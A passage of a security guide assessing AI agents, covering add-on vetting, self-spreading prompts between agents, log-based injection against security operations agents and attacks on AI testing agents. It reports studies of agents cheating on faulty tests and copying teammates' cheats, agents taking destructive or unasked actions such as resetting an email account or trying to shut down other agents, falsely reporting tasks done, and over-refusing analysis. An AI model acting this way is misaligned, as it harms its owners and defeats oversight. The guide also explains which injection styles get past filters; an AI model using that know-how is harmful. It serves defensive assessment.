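Next, the owner should compare the permissions an add-on requests with its purpose. A weather tool, for example, doesn't need to read credentials. But many skills come without a list of the permissions they need. Xiong and Zhang's software found 153,986 signs of sensitive powers, such as running commands or using credentials, and only 450 of them came from formal declarations. According to MITRE, OpenClaw skills also run with all of the agent's privileges, so declaring few permissions doesn't limit what a skill can do. It is safer to run a doubtful add-on in a separate agent that has no access to anything valuable.

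Pinning means fixing an add-on at one exact version and reviewing each update before installing it. This prevents a publisher from replacing reviewed code with something harmful, but it doesn't control what the code downloads later. Unit 42 describes a financial advice skill that fetched its product recommendations from the publisher's server each time it ran, so the publisher could change the advice without changing the skill. Pinning also can't prevent changes to a connector that runs on someone else's server. It delays security fixes too, so somebody has to keep reviewing updates.

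An isolated trial can reveal behaviour that the documentation omits. The tester runs the add-on on a separate machine with invented data and worthless credentials, follows any set-up instructions there, and records every outside address it contacts. Unit 42 recommends comparing those addresses with the documentation. The trial must use the add-on's real functions, because the back door that Koi found in two market-tracking skills ran only during a search. A trial can still miss malicious code that waits for a certain date, or a remote server that turns malicious only after the trial ends.

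Once the agent is in use, someone should review changes to its memory and settings, ideally with a record of the old text, the new text and the source of each change. New recipients, payees, trusted sources and standing tasks deserve the closest attention. But harmful changes can look harmless. Nöther and colleagues used an automated search to find ordinary-looking settings that led an agent to misuse a skill, with no attacker involved. They found at least one such setting for 75.1% of 473 popular skills, and a separate AI judge rated only 8.2% of these settings as malicious. The tests used simulated tools and searched for failures, so they don't measure how often ordinary settings cause harm, but they suggest that a reviewer who looks only for suspicious wording will miss many harmful changes.

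To recover from an attack, the owner needs a copy of the agent's memory, settings and add-ons from before it began. Choosing the right copy is difficult when a false note may have been in memory for weeks, and restoring an old one loses everything legitimate that the agent has learnt since. Removing a malicious skill may not be enough, because some of the early ClawHub skills created scheduled jobs that kept running after the skills were removed. The owner also has to replace any credentials the agent could reach, and delete the hostile email or document, because the agent may otherwise read it again and save the same note.

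## Following messages from one agent to another

Suppose the furniture workshop adds a second agent to pay its bills. This agent can't receive outside email or open web pages, so it has no direct untrusted inputs. But it can receive messages from the agent that handles the mail, which reads whatever strangers write. If a forged email leads the mail agent to report that the timber merchant has new bank details, the payment agent receives a false statement from a trusted internal account.

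An agent's untrusted inputs therefore include those of every agent that can write to it. The indirect ones are easy to miss because a relayed message looks safer than its source. The payment agent's context shows a known sender and a tidy summary, but may not show where the original email came from. A digital signature doesn't solve this because it proves only that the mail agent sent the message.

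Harm can pass between agents in four ways, each with its own remedies.

| Process | What passes between agents | Example at the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed instructions | Text that the receiving agent follows and may send on | A hostile email makes the mail agent send a false payment rule to the other agents |
| Borrowed authority | A request for something the sender can't do itself | The mail agent asks the payment agent to pay a false invoice |
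| Copied habits | An example of how to get work accepted | One agent splits a large order to stay under the approval limit, and others do the same |
| Runaway loops | Messages that cause more messages | Two agents keep asking each other to confirm a delivery date |

### Prompts that copy themselves

A relayed instruction can travel far if it also tells each agent to pass it on. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2024. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), Morris II showed that self-copying prompts could spread through AI applications like a computer worm, and Prompt Infection showed that they could travel in messages between models. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that Morris II worked on simplified email assistants and never gained lasting control of them. The spread ended once the assistants stopped retrieving the poisoned email.

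Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that lasts longer, using unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. The hostile text enters the rules file that the harness loads at every start, and it includes an instruction to send the same text to other agents. A trial succeeded only if the text reached that file, a test command ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the text on during routine use. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, with success rates from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. The researchers also measured how far the text travelled, in chains of up to five steps.

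| How the text reached the next agent | Success rate | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that another agent recommended | 51% | 4.1 |
| A malicious skill that another agent recommended | 82% | 4.8 |
| A direct message containing the text | 55% | 3.0 |

Direct messages produced shorter chains because each agent reworded the text, gradually making it vaguer, whereas a web page or skill stays the same however many agents recommend it.

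These rates are probably higher than they would be in a well-run deployment. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The attacking agent could make three attempts, each up to eight turns long, and nobody else was in the channel to notice.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models. They used an AI model to refine text over many generations until agents that read it adopted an idea or a task and passed it on. In one setting, agents met in pairs and lost their context between sessions, so the text could persist only in their files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful content generally spread less well than harmless content. Agents with other work to do often got sidetracked and never passed the text on.

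When the researchers tried the same method with posts on a local copy of Moltbook, it produced no text that spread well. Some people had tried to spread such text on the real Moltbook, but the researchers found no very successful cases. They call the threat "real but currently limited", which fits the evidence better than predicting imminent epidemics.

The two studies got different results with warnings. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions, and this stopped nearly all spread, even after the researchers refined the hostile text to overcome it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the strongest warning only cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Their attack could also arrive through an installed skill. Once the hostile text was in the same file as the warning, the model often followed whichever gave more concrete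 steps. A warning is easy enough to add that it's worth including, but an assessor shouldn't rely on it to stop an attack.

In the tenth case of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues' two-week study of working OpenClaw agents, a person steered the process by hand. A researcher who was not the owner persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher added "holidays" with special rules, and Ash followed them when reminded, at one point trying to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people whom the document listed as banned. Ash sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to reach Jarvis too.

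In the eleventh case, which took place after the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner made up an emergency involving a named person and told Ash to alert everyone. After this one message, Ash emailed its whole contact list, and failed to post on Moltbook only because its account was suspended. In another case, however, an agent refused to publish a fake system update containing instructions for other agents, even when the researcher encoded the text or put it in an image.

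### When a weak agent asks a strong one

An attacker who can't reach a powerful agent may be able to reach a weaker one that can ask the powerful agent for help, as in the ServiceNow ticket test. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a compromise can spread from one agent to any other that trusts it completely. Its guidance relies on scenarios, and the ServiceNow test was a demonstration, so neither shows how common the problem is.

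A message should be able to request an action without authorising it. As with the purchasing agent, the authority should come from a record that the requester can't change. Limiting every request to the sender's own permissions would make less sense, because the mail agent needs the payment agent for the things it can't do itself.

The form of the message also matters. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they act as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Defined inputs and outputs also help security. If the mail agent can send only a supplier number and an invoice number, a hostile email has almost no way to relay an instruction through it. The numbers can still be wrong, so the payment system has to check them.

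Asking a second agent to confirm a request adds little if both agents rely on the same evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested this with an email to two agents, Doug and Mira. The sender claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the email described as stolen, then treated each other's agreement as further support. If the sender's claim had been true, both would have made the same mistake.

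### Copying a teammate's shortcut

Agents also pass on useful knowledge. In the ninth case of *Agents of Chaos*, Doug had learnt to download research papers and, at a researcher's request, explained the method to Mira. Mira's machine had no browser and the paper site blocked Mira's first attempt, so Doug suggested alternatives until one worked. A bad practice can spread the same way, without an attacker or hidden text.

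The best evidence of this comes from Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and main analyses fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents running six commercial models. About four-fifths of the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

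Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited code written just to satisfy particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped, but it did not stop other agents from cheating. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats in one experiment, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

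In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and all submissions were unlabelled. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. That comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments because, apart from the planted agent, Vaid did not assign which neighbours would cheat. But when the planted honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were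 cheating after three rounds, which suggests that messages influenced the outcome.

The habit of cheating did not always last. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again when they moved to a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting a new session may therefore remove much of a copied habit, provided the agent doesn't pick it up again from the shared record.

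All the tasks were programming problems that agents could not pass honestly, which gave them an unusually strong reason to copy a cheat. A purchasing agent whose honest work normally succeeds would be under less pressure to cheat. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times.

Models from more than one developer can pick up cheating from other agents' work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models that learnt to cheat at coding, then gave the models' work to other agents as examples. After seeing ten examples of the more easily copied cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 85% of its submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 17%, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and received error messages,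 it cheated in up to 29.5% of those cases, depending on which examples it had seen. Cheating also spread through written plans, so checking only the code that agents share would miss some of it.

A similar case arose in a Google DeepMind experiment with a different purpose. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the method for exploiting it spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints. Vaid notes that the agents that reported the cheating had no tools to stop it.

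Warnings work better when they come early. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning when the record already listed the cheat as accepted.

In the sixteenth case of *Agents of Chaos*, one agent warned another about a suspicious request after the second had already complied with it. A researcher had separately asked the two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later, after their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug told Mira that the request looked like social engineering (manipulating someone into giving access), and Mira agreed to refuse such requests from that researcher in future.

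### Conversations that nobody ends

In the fourth case, a researcher who was not the owner tried to trap agents in endless tasks. On the first attempt, Ash checked for changed files for about three minutes and then sensibly stopped. On the second, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. On the third, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code for comparison. It realized its mistake after about six minutes.

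In the fourth attempt, the researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages and add a question each time. This exchange lasted much longer than the earlier ones. Over at least nine days, the agents used about 60,000 tokens and began designing a coordination system that nobody had requested. The cost was trivial, at only about 6,700 tokens a day. The more serious failure is that an outsider started the exchange and nothing in the system ended it. Faster agents with paid tools could run up a large bill in the same way.

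The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which a loop leads to a security breach. A flaw in how agents divide up work makes them repeatedly revise their plans and hand tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which other agents accept as true. With the system in this state, one agent chooses a malicious tool, which sends back harmful instructions, compromises another agent and gains access to sensitive data. Real systems may not fail in this order, but the scenario shows why limiting the number of messages is a security control as well as a way to save money.

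### When spread grows and when it dies out

If each affected agent reaches *k* others, and each of those adopts the content with probability *q*, it will affect *kq* new agents on average. The average number of newly affected agents grows each round when *kq* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. With *k* = 20, *kq* is 0.8 when *q* is 0.04 and 1.2 when *q* is 0.06. The table shows the average number of newly affected agents in each round, starting from ten.

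| Round | *kq* = 0.8 | *kq* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 61.9 |

A difference of two percentage points in *q* therefore determines whether the content dies out. At the higher rate, halving the number of contacts would reduce *kq* to 0.6. Spread below the threshold can still do damage, since the first column would eventually total 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 affected agents. Above the threshold, the content can still die out by chance, and would do so about two times in three if the second case began with a single agent.

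The calculation assumes that each affected agent reaches *k* agents that haven't seen the content before, that every agent has the same *q*, and that agents adopt the content independently. It also assumes that the content doesn't change and that each agent passes it on only once. Real networks differ from these assumptions in several ways.

Agents in one company often share the same contacts, so later rounds reach fewer new agents. But one message to a mailing list or shared library can reach everyone at once. Repeated exposure also raises *q*. In Vaid's tests of gpt-5.6-terra, 17% of agents cheated when they could see no accepted cheat, 58% when they could see one, and 68% when they could see three.

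The independence assumption is especially doubtful when many agents run the same model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave, others are likely to follow. An average *q* of 0.04 could then mean that most messages affect no agents and a few affect nearly all of them.

The content can also become more or less persuasive as agents pass it on. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, rewording weakened the direct messages. But when Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents working on hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro added increasingly persuasive justifications for one kind of cheat.

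Honest work can dilute a bad example. Hu and colleagues express this as

*R* = *kθ* / *u*

where *k* is now the number of examples each agent reads, *θ* is the chance that it copies a cheat when one example contains it, and *u* is the chance that it succeeds when none does. A small share of cheats grows if *R* is above 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents read five examples and copy a single cheat 4% of the time. If they solve half their tasks honestly, *R* is 5 × 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If they solve only a tenth, it is 2. Cheating is therefore most likely to spread where the work is hardest.

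Zhang and colleagues used a version of the first calculation to project how their attack might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. With five contacts per round, their success rates give values of 2.0 to 4.2. They project that at least 95% of agents would stay infected even if owners cleaned up 5% of infections each round. But they assumed the number of contacts, assumed that contacts were spread evenly across the network, and used success rates from a quiet test channel. Similar attacks failed on the copy of Moltbook, which is a good reason not to treat this projection as a forecast.

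### Tracing the routes and cutting them

An assessor can start with the agent that could do the most harm and work backwards. For the workshop's payment agent, the assessor lists everything that can put text in its context. The list includes the mail agent, which can do so directly, and anything that writes to a shared folder, a task queue, a ticket or a common memory. The assessor then does the same for each of those sources until reaching people or outside content.

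Some routes that messages take between agents won't appear in the design. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's communicated during a web-search task by leaving 18,000 posts on a German message board. OpenAI agents had also shared an unauthorised message board during a security test in July 2026. Any site where one agent can post and another can read is a possible channel, so the assessor should compare the planned routes with network logs.

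For each route, the assessor should find out what actions a message can trigger without other evidence. If a note from the mail agent is enough to change a supplier's bank details, then anyone who can email the workshop may be able to change them. The receiving agent should also be able to see where a claim came from, because a claim in a supplier's email should be treated differently from the owner's approval.

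The last step is to find where a chain can break. The controls below leave different parts of the problem in place.

| Control | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields instead of free text | Most relayed instructions | An agent sends a false value |
| Blocking dangerous commands | The blocked action | The agent still passes the instructions on |
| Preventing lasting changes to the rules file | Hostile rules that survive a restart | Spread within a session or through other files |
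| Checking work before others can see it | Many copied shortcuts | The check misses some, or rejects good work |
| A limit on messages, time and spending | Endless loops | Slow spread that stays under the limit |

Zhang and colleagues compared the second and third controls. Blocking commands stopped every test payload, but agents still passed on the hostile text in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the block. An owner who saw no harmful commands could wrongly conclude that the attack had failed. Running all the tools in a temporary sandbox, which discarded any change to the rules file when the session ended, reduced both figures to zero.

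OpenClaw already included that sandbox, but none of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had it switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical owners, so the assessor has to check the setting on the machine itself. The sandbox also discards legitimate changes to the rules, so someone has to handle those.

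## Assessing a security operations agent

A security operations agent assists a team called a security operations centre. Laptops, servers, firewalls and login services send their records to a central log system, which applies detection rules to them and raises alerts. The team's analysts sort the alerts, investigate the ones that look real, write up what happened and contain the intruder, for example by isolating a machine from the network.

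Agents now work at all of these stages. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* suggests using AI to sort alerts, piece records together to explain an incident, and run response procedures for several incidents at once. *Beyond the Chatbot* (Smith and Sharma, 2026) describes a set of agents at Salesforce that go from an alert to containment in under ten minutes, though that figure comes from the company's own demonstration.

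### Why the team can't filter out the evidence

The furniture workshop's owner could stop the mail agent from reading strangers' email and lose only some convenience. A security team can't keep its agent from reading strangers' text, because that text is part of the evidence the agent has to examine. A web server records the address each visitor requests and whatever browser name the visitor's software sends. A login service records the usernames people try, including the ones that fail. Anyone can write in these fields without an account, and the fields often hold a lot of text. In a test for LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, Windows recorded all 240 characters that a researcher typed into the username and domain fields of a failed login, although the documentation limited usernames to 20 characters.

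Deleting the fields that a visitor can fill in would remove useful evidence, since a strange username or program name is often the first sign of an attack. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) instead proposes keeping these fields separate from those the cloud provider generates. Software would group events using only the provider's fields, such as the credential used, and would shorten the visitor's text and mark it as data before the model reads it. The prototype groups events this way but doesn't yet shorten or mark the text. Even with these steps, the model would still have to read the attacker's text to judge it.

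Filters that look for hostile text have had mixed results. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) put 200 hostile messages into log entries. A small model detected 25% of them unaided and 94.5% with a filter, which wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. But the messages came from public collections of prompts designed to break a model's safety rules, which tend to stand out in a log. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) wrote 32 attacks that looked like ordinary repair instructions. Microsoft's commercial filter detected one and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text outside a log.

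Any hostile text that gets past the filters reaches an agent with some of the widest access in the company, including to records of what every employee does.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested 48 combinations of four attacks, four defences and three tasks on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each combination used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious entry harmless, and text disguised as encoded data failed at every task. Text presented as a message from the security team worked much better, as did text that imitated the end of the log and added a false verdict.

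| Attack and defence | Sorting | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, no defence | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| False authority, strictest defence | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| False verdict, no defence | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| False verdict, strictest defence | 16% | 38% | 10% |

The strictest defence labelled each field as untrusted and restricted the model to a fixed set of answers. It cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but both averages include the two attacks that mostly failed, so they understate the success rate a competent attacker could expect.

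Summaries were the most vulnerable because the model has to choose what to mention. The false verdict worked in 96% of cases, and in nearly all of them the model left out the attack or played it down rather than calling the entry harmless. A monitor that searched for the word "benign" would therefore have missed nearly all of these failures.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found higher attack success rates in a larger test, described in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They ran their LogInject benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile, on three production models. The attacks tried to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the output, and they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting an attack across several entries, to get past filters that check one entry at a time, worked 76.4% of the time. With input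 filters, firmer instructions and output checks combined, 8.4% of attacks still worked. That rate is still high because an attacker can easily keep writing log entries, and if attempts were independent, ten would give a 58% chance of at least one success.

*The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, reports a much lower rate of 16.1% over 2,250 runs on five open models. In the system it tested, software first searched the logs for relevant entries, so a hostile entry could affect a summary only if the search returned it.

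Real log systems also shorten, reformat and drop text. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a study for the DEF CON 34 security conference, John Seymour of Salesforce catalogued which attacker-written fields survive in a production log system, then tested whether text in each one reached and steered the agents. The published abstract gives no success rates, so the study is more useful for its method. An assessor can put a harmless marker in each field of the company's own systems and see which markers arrive in the agent's context.

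### Do results on older models still apply?

Attack success rates don't carry over well from simulations to real models, or from one model to another. Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini and also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. The simulation predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time when the analyst sorted undefended logs, but the actual rate with gpt-4o-mini was zero. Shah ran the same attacks on eight models that were free to make repairs. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it in none of 160.

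But a perfect score on one set of attacks is weak evidence that an agent will resist another. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the security company Tenet used a firewall's log to attack Claude Code, which was running the same Sonnet 4.6, and succeeded 90% of the time.

The best evidence on a current model comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which tested Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite in a simulated company of 200 people. Fixed commands planted in the logs made flash-lite close one attack alert and Gemini 4 close none. Canale then had an AI attacker write cover stories, such as a program name suggesting approved maintenance, and try again after each failure. The cover stories made Gemini 4 dismiss 4 of 24 attacks on the first attempt and no more in the next three.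 Flash-lite dismissed 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight.

Canale's attacker could see each verdict, which a real intruder usually can't, but the first attempts didn't depend on that. The newer model resists better, but as with gpt-4o-mini, crude commands fail and plausible stories sometimes work. A vendor that tests its agent only with obvious commands therefore leaves out the attacks that can succeed.

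Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers. Slides from a 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference report that injections aimed at AI analysis have appeared in real attacks, but they don't establish how seriously these injections threaten working security teams.

### Four ways the defence can fail

Seymour separates four outcomes: a missed intrusion, a false trail, an analysis that can't finish, and a harmful response by the defender's own tools.

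A missed intrusion is the hardest error to notice, because a closed alert looks like finished work. In *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson changed one piece of evidence at a time and found that a single attacker-written field could reverse an agent's verdict while its reasoning stayed coherent. Wilson recommends monitoring silent closures first.

The agent can also miss intrusions without being deceived. In one test, Canale's detection software found 39 attacks. After reviewing the alerts, Gemini 4 left no alert open for 12 of those attacks, and flash-lite left none open for 17.

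Training can make this worse. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| | Alert is a false alarm | Alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model closes it | +1 | −1 |
| Model sends it to a person | 0 | +0.5 |

If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns an average reward of (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*. Closing has the higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, even for an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar attacks before this training and 43% to 86% after it, across six runs. Canale considers the incentive a likely but unproven explanation for the increase, because a fivefold penalty for closing attacks had mixed results. A buyer should still ask how a vendor weighed a missed attack against an unnecessary review.

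In a false trail, the agent sends analysts to the wrong place. A LevelBlue researcher planted text in a failed login, and the model's summary then named a payroll computer instead of the real machine and advised investigating a false network address. This was a single demonstration on an unnamed model, so it shows only that the failure is possible. Ordinary software would catch it by comparing the machine and address in the summary with the original record.

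A model may refuse to carry out an analysis. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to harden a system. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent might give up and still report the task as complete. Filters can also prevent analysis. The filter that Koutidis and colleagues tested withholds blocked entries from the main model. An intruder could therefore keep the agent from analysing an incriminating entry by adding an obvious injection to it, unless the harness passes blocked entries to a person.

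The filter also raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on the researchers' single computer. At that speed, one computer handling requests one at a time would process about 6,100 a day, and an attacker can generate log entries much faster.

Tenet's attack is an example of a harmful response. The researchers sent a website a request containing text that looked like a scanner's report of a fault, and the site's firewall blocked and logged it. In the demonstration, when a user asked an agent to review and fix errors, the agent changed the records that direct the site's visitors and email, which could send both to the attacker. Although the firewall worked correctly, the damage was possible because the agent could both read the firewall's log and change the site's settings.

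Koutidis and colleagues limit this danger by letting the model choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Other software checks the details and writes the command. This prevents an attacker from inventing commands, but the agent can still choose the wrong target. Acting against the correct target can also do damage. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested defending agents that could remove user accounts. The simulated intruder mostly took over the main administrator account, and removing that account broke the machine.

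### What automation saves

With no agent, people have to read everything that the detection rules flag. In Canale's simulated company, simple rules produced about 4,640 false alarms a day. Better conventional software reduced more than 420,000 daily events to 85 alerts before any language model was involved. Having a person check every alert still meant 76 reviews a day, or more than 12 hours of work at ten minutes each, for a company of 200 people. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within a limit of ten false alarms a day fell by half.

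Automation also saves time during an attack. Canale compared having a person review every alert to letting a model isolate machines and close alerts without approval.

| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The difference matters because an intruder can copy a customer database in twenty minutes. But the faster median covers only the 17 attacks that the model contained, not the ones it dismissed. The human delay in the simulation is also an assumption based on working hours, and a team with nobody on duty at night could take far longer.

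Canale's most successful design gave the model a narrower role. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to people, and Gemini 4 could close other alerts only when it reported high confidence. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Of the 127 attacks the software detected, 102 went to analysts regardless of the model's conclusion, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. When Canale repeated the test on new simulated data, the model dismissed 4 of 23. This is good evidence that an agent can remove much of the routine work with a modest increase in missed attacks, provided ordinary software decides which alerts it may close.

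### One agent at three permission levels

Suppose a company wants an agent that reads alerts, looks up identity records and can isolate a machine. An intruder has taken over a laptop in the accounts department and runs a program whose name suggests an approved support session. The detection rules raise an alert.

The assessor should first check what "read-only" means in the product. Some agents can't act on any machine but decide which alerts people see. Such an agent can hide an intrusion from them, so it isn't read-only. In the comparison below, the read-only version just adds a note to each alert.

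| | Read-only | Propose and approve | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An analyst reads every alert and the agent's note | An analyst accepts or rejects each proposal | The agent closes alerts and isolates machines |
| Gain from a cover story | A reassuring note on an alert that stays open | A proposal to close, which a hurried analyst may accept | The alert closes and nobody looks |
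| Gain from a false trail | Analysts lose time on the wrong machine | A proposal to isolate the wrong machine | The wrong machine goes offline |
| Cost of delay | The intruder keeps working until an analyst has investigated | The intruder keeps working until someone approves | Little, if the agent recognises the attack |

The identity records can help in all three versions because the intruder didn't write them. They might show that the laptop belongs to an accountant who has no reason to run support tools. If the program's name cites a support ticket, the harness can check whether that ticket exists. When Canale withheld this kind of context from flash-lite, the share of attacks that still reached analysts fell from 30% to 21%. The agent should be able to look up only the people and machines named in the alert, since a hostile entry could otherwise lead it to copy other employees' details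 into a report.

Propose and approve is the best starting point for this agent, but only if the approver can see more than the agent's summary. The approval screen should show the original log fields, each labeled with who could have written it, next to the identity record. Otherwise, an intruder who plants false text in the logs can mislead the approver through the agent's summary. Approvers also tire of repeated requests.

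The weakness of this version is the wait for approval at night. The company could let the agent automatically isolate up to three ordinary laptops at a time, for an hour, while the harness calls someone. The harness would require approval to isolate servers, login systems or the security team's own machines. An attacker with complete control of the agent could then take three laptops offline for an hour, which would be a tolerable disruption. This fits the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to allow autonomous actions only when they are narrow, approved in advance and reversible.

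Closing alerts calls for more caution than isolating laptops, even though it seems milder. An employee whose laptop goes offline will complain within minutes, but nobody will report a wrongly closed alert that they never saw. The night-time agent should therefore leave alerts open, or close only those below a risk score that the model can't change.

Wrongful isolations may make up a much larger share of the agent's isolations in practice than in tests. In Canale's simulation, the automatic version took 16 actions a day, 2 of which targeted innocent activity. The simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day. If a real company of the same size had one attack a day and the same amount of innocent activity, correct actions would fall from 14 a day to about 0.3, while wrongful ones would stay at 2. About seven in eight actions would be mistakes. A company can measure its own rate by running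 the agent for a few weeks with isolation switched off and recording what the agent would have done.

### When the target attacks the tester

Security teams also use agents to attack their own systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. These agents have to explore machines that an attacker may already control. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source testing agents with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They assumed an attacker who controls only the system under test and knows nothing about the agent.

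In all 12, the attacker could get the agent to run hostile code in its own working environment. The method misleads the agent about what it has found and exploits its tendency to pursue anything that looks like a successful result. It needs no planted instructions. In ten of the 12, the attacker could then take over the tester's computer. Three of those ten had no sandbox, and most of the others separated their parts too weakly to contain the attack.

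A testing agent may hold access keys and a list of the company's unfixed weaknesses, so a takeover could be worse than the faults it was meant to find. Pasquini and colleagues recommend assuming that the model will act maliciously and designing the surrounding system to contain it. To do this, the team should run the agent on a disposable machine that can reach only the approved target, and keep its keys and earlier results elsewhere. The researchers also released BlackSea, a tool that lets defenders use the same technique against criminals' AI agents when they break into a system.

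## Finding harm that needs no attacker

Suppose the furniture workshop's owner asks the agent to clear out old quotes, and no outsider has tampered with anything. The agent can still do harm in three ways. It can misunderstand the request, deleting every quote more than a month old when the owner meant only the ones customers had turned down. It can understand the request but carry it out destructively, for example by emptying the whole folder because it has no tool for deleting single files. It can also cross a boundary stated in its instructions, such as a lock on the folder, by using an administrator's password from an old email.

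A clearer request would prevent the misunderstanding, and a better tool would remove the reason to empty the folder. Neither would protect the lock, because the agent already had the rule. The owner would have to make sure the password doesn't work for the agent.

An agent can also report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. A false report can hide any of these failures during the hours when they are easiest to repair.

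### The email that was still there

The first case in *Agents of Chaos* combines a destructive action with a false report. Natalie, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash, emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but when Natalie kept pressing, it looked for alternatives and found that it could reset its entire email account on its own machine, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked Natalie to confirm, then reset the account.

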